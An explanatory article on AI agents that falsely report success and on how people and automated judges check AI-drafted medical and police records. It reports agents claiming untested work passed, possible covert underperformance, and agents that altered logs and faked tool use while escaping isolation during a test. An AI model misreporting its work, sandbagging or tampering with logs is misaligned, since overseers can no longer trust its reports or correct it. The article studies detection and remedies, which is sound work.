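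When OpenAI released the model in September, it warned that if the model covertly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it", in a passage quoted by the news site Transformer. Poorer results alone wouldn't show that a model was holding back on purpose, since it might just be worse at that kind of work.

### Does a false report have to be deliberate?

Researchers disagree about how much intent matters. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines a covert action as the "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, which evaluates AI models, also covers agents that deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It gives each incident one score for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and another for what the agent did to conceal this. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve some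 of both.

Neither Guo's team nor Smyth's team includes intent in its definition. Guo's team still uses the word "deception", but applies it to any report that makes the task look more successful than the log does. Smyth's team uses the more neutral word "overclaiming" for a report that contradicts evidence the agent has already received.

The agent's intent makes no difference to a user deciding whether to release a program, because the 8 tests are missing whether the agent hid them or lost count. Intent does matter in deciding whether to call the report "dishonest", a word that normally implies the speaker had some grasp of the truth, and in choosing a remedy.

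The Xarelto case was a hidden failure, because the log contained a clear sign of failure before the agent answered. The database case was an assumed success, because no such sign had appeared when the agent made an edit and reported the result it expected. An agent that assumes success needs to run the program before reporting on it, but one that hides failures may have run every check already and needs a reason to report the results.

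An agent can be honestly mistaken when it reports that a program works. A false report that it tested the program is harder to explain as an honest mistake, because the agent has just been working from the log of its own actions. If a builder told a homeowner that he had tested the wiring when he hadn't, she would call him dishonest even if he sincerely believed the wiring was safe.

Even so, an agent can receive evidence without using it. Guo's team suggests that a failed download may appear to a model as one minor line of text among many, and that the model then continues as if the download had worked. Researchers could investigate this by copying an agent just before it reports and asking the copy which files it has opened. If the copy wrongly lists all of them, the agent has probably lost track. If the copy lists the right ones but the agent still claims to have read everything, the agent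 had the correct information available. That would be close to dishonesty but wouldn't prove it, because the question might prompt the copy to look back at evidence the agent wasn't using. Similarly, models that transcribe handwriting can read a digit correctly when asked about it and then change it to fix a sum.

### Rewarding an agent for admitting failure

OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

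Later OpenAI models still had the problem. In Guo's tests, GPT-5, which OpenAI had also trained to be less deceptive, never hid that a document didn't exist. But it hid a missing download tool in 72.5% of tasks and a broken file reader in 62.5%. In the file reviews, three GPT-5.6 models falsely claimed completeness in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled the user in 93.6%, counting runs where they said nothing about the gap. Neither study tested the same models without the training, so it may have helped, but it didn't make them honest about every kind of failure.

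Smyth's team offers an explanation that would hold even with good graders. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always finished them, it would have behaved the same whether it had learned to report what it did or to report completion at the end of every job. The difference would appear only later, on longer or more tedious jobs.

OpenAI's *confessions* method, from 2025, separates honesty from success by asking for another report:

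1. The agent does the job and gives its usual answer, which a grader scores in the usual way.
2. The agent then writes a second report, the confession, on whether it complied with its instructions.
3. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, so an accurate admission of failure earns as much as an accurate report of success.

Suppose an agent skips 8 of 50 tests, and graders notice an unadmitted gap 30% of the time. If the agent writes only one report and incomplete work earns nothing, falsely reporting "all 50 tests pass" earns 0.7 points on average, while admitting the gap earns 0. Adding a separately scored confession worth another point changes these results.

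| What the agent writes | Average score for the answer | Average score for the confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer, then denial | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| False answer, then confession | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| False answer, then confession, if the confession also cancels the score for the answer | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Confessing earns a higher score than denying, even when the grader misses most gaps, provided that the developer never uses the confession to lower the other score. The example also assumes that the grader can confirm a true confession. This is easier than finding a gap unaided, because a grader who reads "I didn't run tests 43 to 50" knows where to look.

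The incentive in the table applies only to the confession, so the agent has no reason to correct its false answer, and a user who reads only the answer is no better off. An agent that wrongly assumes its work succeeded will probably write in its confession that it complied. An agent could also learn to confess only what it predicts the grader will find, which is the same problem as a reporter that learns to say what people would believe.

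### Building the report from the log

A program can count tests, so the count doesn't have to depend on the agent's honesty. If the agent ran 42 of 50 tests, the program can write "42 of 50 tests run" from the log and leave the agent to explain why the other 8 did not run. This gives the agent less opportunity to misreport its actions, though it still has to interpret them.

Many real reports go wrong in interpreting the results. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent had repaired an add-on for a larger program and tested it against a simple stand-in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the add-on should start normally. When the user tried it, it froze. Checking a log would only have confirmed that the test passed, so Yang's team recommends that each claim of success specify the version of the work, the test conditions, the supporting record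 and anything that remains unchecked. Here, the agent would have reported that the add-on passed with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it with the real program.

Scientific papers need a link between each number and the experiment that produced it. Alfaqeeh's team found that checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. They built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the checker found 0.87487 in a results file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the checker didn't accept it because the best match was a setting.

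To guard against chance matches, the checker repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of altered values that match at least as well) / 11

and accepts the original only if *p* is at most 0.1. Since 1/11 is about 0.09 and 2/11 is about 0.18, the true number has to match better than all ten alternatives.

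Human reviewers agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 numbers it accepted (92%). But the checker accepted only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were also traceable. A missing link is therefore a reason for someone to look, but it isn't evidence of misconduct.

The methods catch different failures.

| What happened | Agent's usual report | Confession | Report built from the log |
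|---|---|---|---|
| Agent skipped 8 of 50 tests | May claim that all 50 passed | Should admit the gap, if the agent hasn't lost track | Shows 42 tests |
| Agent assumed that an edit worked | Claims success | Probably claims success again | Shows the edit and no test of it |
| Agent reported a number from the wrong run | Gives the number | Probably repeats the mistake | Shows the mismatch if the number links to its source |
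| Agent did worse work than it could have | Describes the work accurately | Could admit it, but a grader would struggle to confirm it | Shows nothing unusual |

Developers also have to avoid penalties that teach agents to be vague. An agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims can write "some work may remain" after every job. Yang's team suggests testing for this by giving a grader three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. The grader should give the work the same score each time, and give only the accurate report a high score for honesty.

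A log is also only as reliable as the software that keeps it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to beat a test. Some expected a grader to read their logs and experimented with altering those logs. Smyth and colleagues recount that METR later examined about 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence of faked tool use in at least 96. The program that writes the log therefore has to run where the agent can't change it.

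## Do the people and programs that check a record notice the change?

People who defend AI drafting usually point out that a human reviews the draft and signs it. In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general criticised the AI scribes the province had approved for doctors. The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that practitioners will always review the notes before a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026).

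Review protects against errors only if it happens and the reviewer can find them. *From authoring to editing*, a framework for training doctors to use AI scribes, sets out these two conditions and argues that the published evidence addresses neither, because studies of scribes in clinics have mostly measured time and workload.

### Why a silent correction is hard to see

Reviewers are good at noticing things that look odd. When police in Heber City, Utah, tried out report-writing software, it picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Any officer reviewing that report would notice the mistake before signing it.

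"Feet examined, normal" doesn't look odd to the doctor, because it appears where she expects it and describes what she meant to do and nearly always does. To reject it, she has to remember that she didn't examine this patient's feet, and nothing in the draft reminds her. She can overlook an omission just as easily. If she departed from usual practice by prescribing an antibiotic for a cold and the draft leaves that out, there is no false sentence for her to notice.

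A clinician's memory of a visit also fades. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 100 clinicians at an Australian hospital service. One doctor found a long passage in a draft and didn't know whether the events in it had happened. "I'm just trusting what it wrote down," the doctor said of visits they couldn't fully recall. The same doctor said double-checking could take as long as writing the note, so a thorough review can use up the time the scribe was supposed to save.

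Some signers can't check the draft. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, one physician assumed that the scribe was accurate even for visits in languages the physician didn't speak.

### How much signers change

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in California, in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor could supply editing data for 960 of them. Doctors left 143 of these (14.9%) unedited, and in the median note they changed 9.0% of the words. One doctor changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%.

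The doctors also rated 356 drafts for errors. They found at least one potentially serious error in 19 of them (5.3%), such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

If serious errors were as common in unedited notes as in the rest, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits (7,545 × 0.053 × 0.149). The real number may be lower, because doctors usually fix serious errors they notice. But a doctor can also edit a note's wording and still miss the error. A doctor may have read a note and left it unedited, since 68% of the rated drafts had no reported problem.

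The pilot probably undercounts silent corrections. Doctors rated drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours later, and the pilot didn't compare the drafts with transcripts, so it counts only the errors that doctors noticed. In one draft, the scribe had inserted advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave. The doctor noticed the error but rated its severity as 0, and the published counts put zero-rated errors in the same row as notes with no concerns.

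Surveys also suggest that checking is incomplete. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for documents every week, mostly ChatGPT. On average, these users said they checked 70% of drafts line by line, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. Nearly two thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who used scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly every document and 16% a tenth or fewer. People may overstate how carefully they check, so they could be checking less than these figures suggest.

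### What reviewers miss when researchers plant the errors

In 2025, Biro and colleagues measured what reviewers miss by planting errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and having physicians review the replies. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors, and about the same share of the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The physicians didn't have the source document beside the draft. Other published studies found detection rates as high as 92%, but on easier tasks.

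Doctors signing a note about a visit might do better than these physicians did when replying to messages, because they attended the visit and may remember it. But they could also do worse with silent corrections, because silent corrections match what a doctor expects to read and the planted errors weren't designed to.

Having the source helps only if the reviewer forms a judgement from it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists had the source, the mammogram, in front of them throughout, but when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to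 46% among very experienced ones.

The experiment used a simulated system with many errors, so these figures don't predict error rates in a hospital. But they suggest that attaching the recording to the draft isn't enough. A doctor who first lists the examinations she did and then opens the draft has an independent record to compare it with.

### What an automated checker can catch

Since doctors have little time to check, a hospital might use a second model, an *LLM judge*, to compare each note with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), from the team behind the census of three scribes, tested how well this works. The researchers made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 of the evaluation pairs, the flawed note left out a fact from the transcript, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered fact.

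The main measure, *paired discrimination*, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note lower, with each tie counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight simple judges ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The best judge on omissions scored the flawed note lower in 43% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41%.

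The researchers suggest that this is because the judge can check an invented examination in the note against the transcript, whereas an omission leaves no sentence to check. Telling the judge to look for missing facts, or asking it eight times, mostly changed how many notes it flagged and did little to help it distinguish complete notes from incomplete ones.

Changing the task worked better. In the researchers' *pipeline*, a model lists the important facts in the transcript before it sees the note, then checks whether the note includes each one. On a smaller set of pairs set aside for testing, a version of this method scored 0.79 on omissions, while the best simple judge scored between 0.53 and 0.65 across three runs.

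When a simple judge had the list but still gave the whole note one score, its performance improved from 0.57 to 0.63, about a third of the total gain. The separate yes-or-no answers added the rest. One missing fact among 38 barely changes an overall score, so the researchers flagged a note whenever any critical fact was absent. A cheaper method, a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check them itself, caught more omissions but raised more false alarms.

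The next table applies their results to 1,000 notes, of which 180 have an omission, the rate that doctors reported at UC Davis.

| Checker | Omissions caught | Complete notes flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge, test notes | 8.3% | 6.5% | 15 | 53 | 22% |
| Pipeline, test notes | 24.6% | 2.7% | 44 | 22 | 67% |
| Single prompt, test notes | 36.9% | 6.2% | 66 | 51 | 57% |
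| Pipeline, commercial scribes' notes | 51.7% | 22.4% | 93 | 184 | 34% |
| Single prompt, commercial scribes' notes | 85.1% | 44.2% | 153 | 362 | 30% |
| Single prompt, commercial scribes' notes, stricter threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% | 58 | 43 | 58% |

Both methods flagged far more of the commercial scribes' notes because those notes leave out more facts overall, so some of the "false" flags may be correct. But a clinic that used the test settings would receive hundreds of doubtful flags, and its staff would soon start ignoring them. With the stricter threshold, the single prompt would miss 122 of the 180 omissions.

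The main judge was GPT-5.4, and newer models may do better. A Gemini model was better than GPT-5.4 at flagging omissions in single notes, but it was also much better at finding added facts than missing ones.

A checker built to find omissions can be poor at finding inventions. The pipeline's overall score reached only 0.66 on added or altered facts, because inventing a fact doesn't remove any of the facts on the pipeline's list. A hospital would need one program to check each sentence of the note against the transcript and another to check each important fact in the transcript against the note. The first should catch "feet examined, normal", and the second has some chance of catching a missing antibiotic. Neither will detect that the doctor skipped the foot examination if neither the transcript nor the note mentions feet. A program would need a list of steps from the guideline to detect that.

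Both comparisons depend on the transcript. The researchers also ran a judge without a source on medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. It reached 0.83, because a clinically wrong statement can look wrong even without the source. A silent correction usually looks clinically right, so a judge without the source has little evidence of the change.

### How Ontario chose its scribes

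A health system can also check scribes before doctors use them. Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave vendors two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the assessors' comments and found inaccuracies in the notes from all 20 approved vendors.

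Nine vendors' scribes invented content. Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings discussed this. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one test. Two recordings are too few to establish how often each scribe errs. The results may also overstate the scribes' accuracy, because vendors produced the notes offline and could have submitted the best of several attempts.

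The assessors noticed these errors, but their findings counted for little in the scoring.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Approved vendors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| System security controls | 63 | 11% | 45 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| All criteria | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points for approval but no minimum score for accuracy, so it could score zero for accuracy, lose another 139 points elsewhere and still pass. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores. It rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy and security more weight in future purchases of AI systems, arguing that its mandatory requirements also covered them.

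Ontario issued guidance telling doctors to review their notes but didn't make them confirm in the software that they had done so. Supply Ontario has agreed to explore whether future contracts can require confirmation. It would make it clearer who is responsible, but a doctor can click a button without reading the note.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), doctors who use scribes argue that the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified statements about themselves is more worrying than the invented content the audit found. The C.D. Howe Institute cautions in a communiqué (2026) that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025 and that the products change quickly. That is a good reason to repeat the tests, since a doctor's signature on a note doesn't show whether the latest update made the scribe better or worse.

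### Police reports

Police officers also sign reports drafted by AI, and those reports can help send someone to prison. Axon, which makes body cameras, launched Draft One in 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft report. Like an AI medical scribe, it misses anything that happens in silence.

Draft One leaves bracketed placeholders for details that the officer has to supply, such as what a suspect looked like. The officer fills in or deletes each one, edits the text and takes responsibility for it. A placeholder marks a gap, as "not stated in the recording" does in a clinical note, but it can't help where the model has filled the gap with a plausible sentence. Police departments can also turn on a setting that inserts obviously wrong sentences to check that officers read the drafts. Deleting one of these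 shows that the officer read that sentence, but not that he compared the rest of the draft with the footage.

Suppose an officer asks a handcuffed man, "Whose knife is that on the seat?", gets an answer and only then reads him his rights. If Draft One's version of the report puts the warning first, the officer may remember it that way, because he knows that is the proper order. He may then sign the report in good faith, and a court might admit an answer it should have excluded. There is little public evidence on how often Draft One makes errors like this.

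In 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it wouldn't accept narratives written with AI assistance. It had seen an otherwise good report that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene, and it worried that officers would overlook small errors and certify them as true.

Critics also object that Draft One doesn't keep its drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that the original text disappears once the officer has finished with it. EFF quoted an Axon product manager who said the company designed it this way to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. If an officer's testimony later contradicts his report, he can blame the software, and nobody can check whether he is right.

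Axon replied in a statement to Ars Technica that Draft One follows the established police practice of saving only the final, approved report. It added that officers remain fully responsible for their reports and that a permanent log shows when an officer has used Draft One. Axon is right that departments never kept the sentences an officer crossed out, but the officer wrote those drafts alone. Draft One and the officer both write an AI-assisted report, and the log doesn't show which words came from the software.

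California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep more. For a report written wholly or partly with AI, an agency must:

- state on the report that AI helped to write it, and name the program
- have the officer sign to confirm that he reviewed the contents and that the facts are true
- keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report
- keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it worked from

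A first draft can show whether the software or the officer put the warning before the question in the report, but not which the officer actually said first in the car, because the draft may already contain the error. Only the footage can show that. The law makes agencies identify the footage, but other rules determine how long they keep it.

### What a signature is worth

An investigator who doubts a line in a signed record can learn different things depending on what the clinic or police department has kept.

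| What survives | Who introduced the line? | Does the recording support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record only | Unknown | Unknown |
| Signed record and first draft | Known | Unknown |
| Signed record and recording | Often unknown | Known |
| All three | Known | Known |

If the source survives, other people can check what the signer vouched for, and they don't have to check every record. If 5% of a clinic's notes contain a line that the recording doesn't support, a careful comparison of 60 randomly chosen notes with their recordings has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The auditor would still have to ask the doctor about examinations she might have done in silence. Signers who know their records may be checked this way also have more reason to read the draft properly.

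Without the source, a signature still shows who is responsible for the record, but it is weak evidence that a routine line is true. In the earlier example of a scribe that writes "examined" whenever nobody mentions feet, the line is true 78% of the time. Suppose doctors approve every true line and catch a third of the false ones, which is roughly the best rate in the study of patient messages. The probability that a signed line is true is then

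0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22 × 2/3) ≈ 84%.

The doctor's signature raises the probability that a line is true by six percentage points. About one signed line in six is still false, and an auditor cannot tell which ones after the clinic has deleted the recording.
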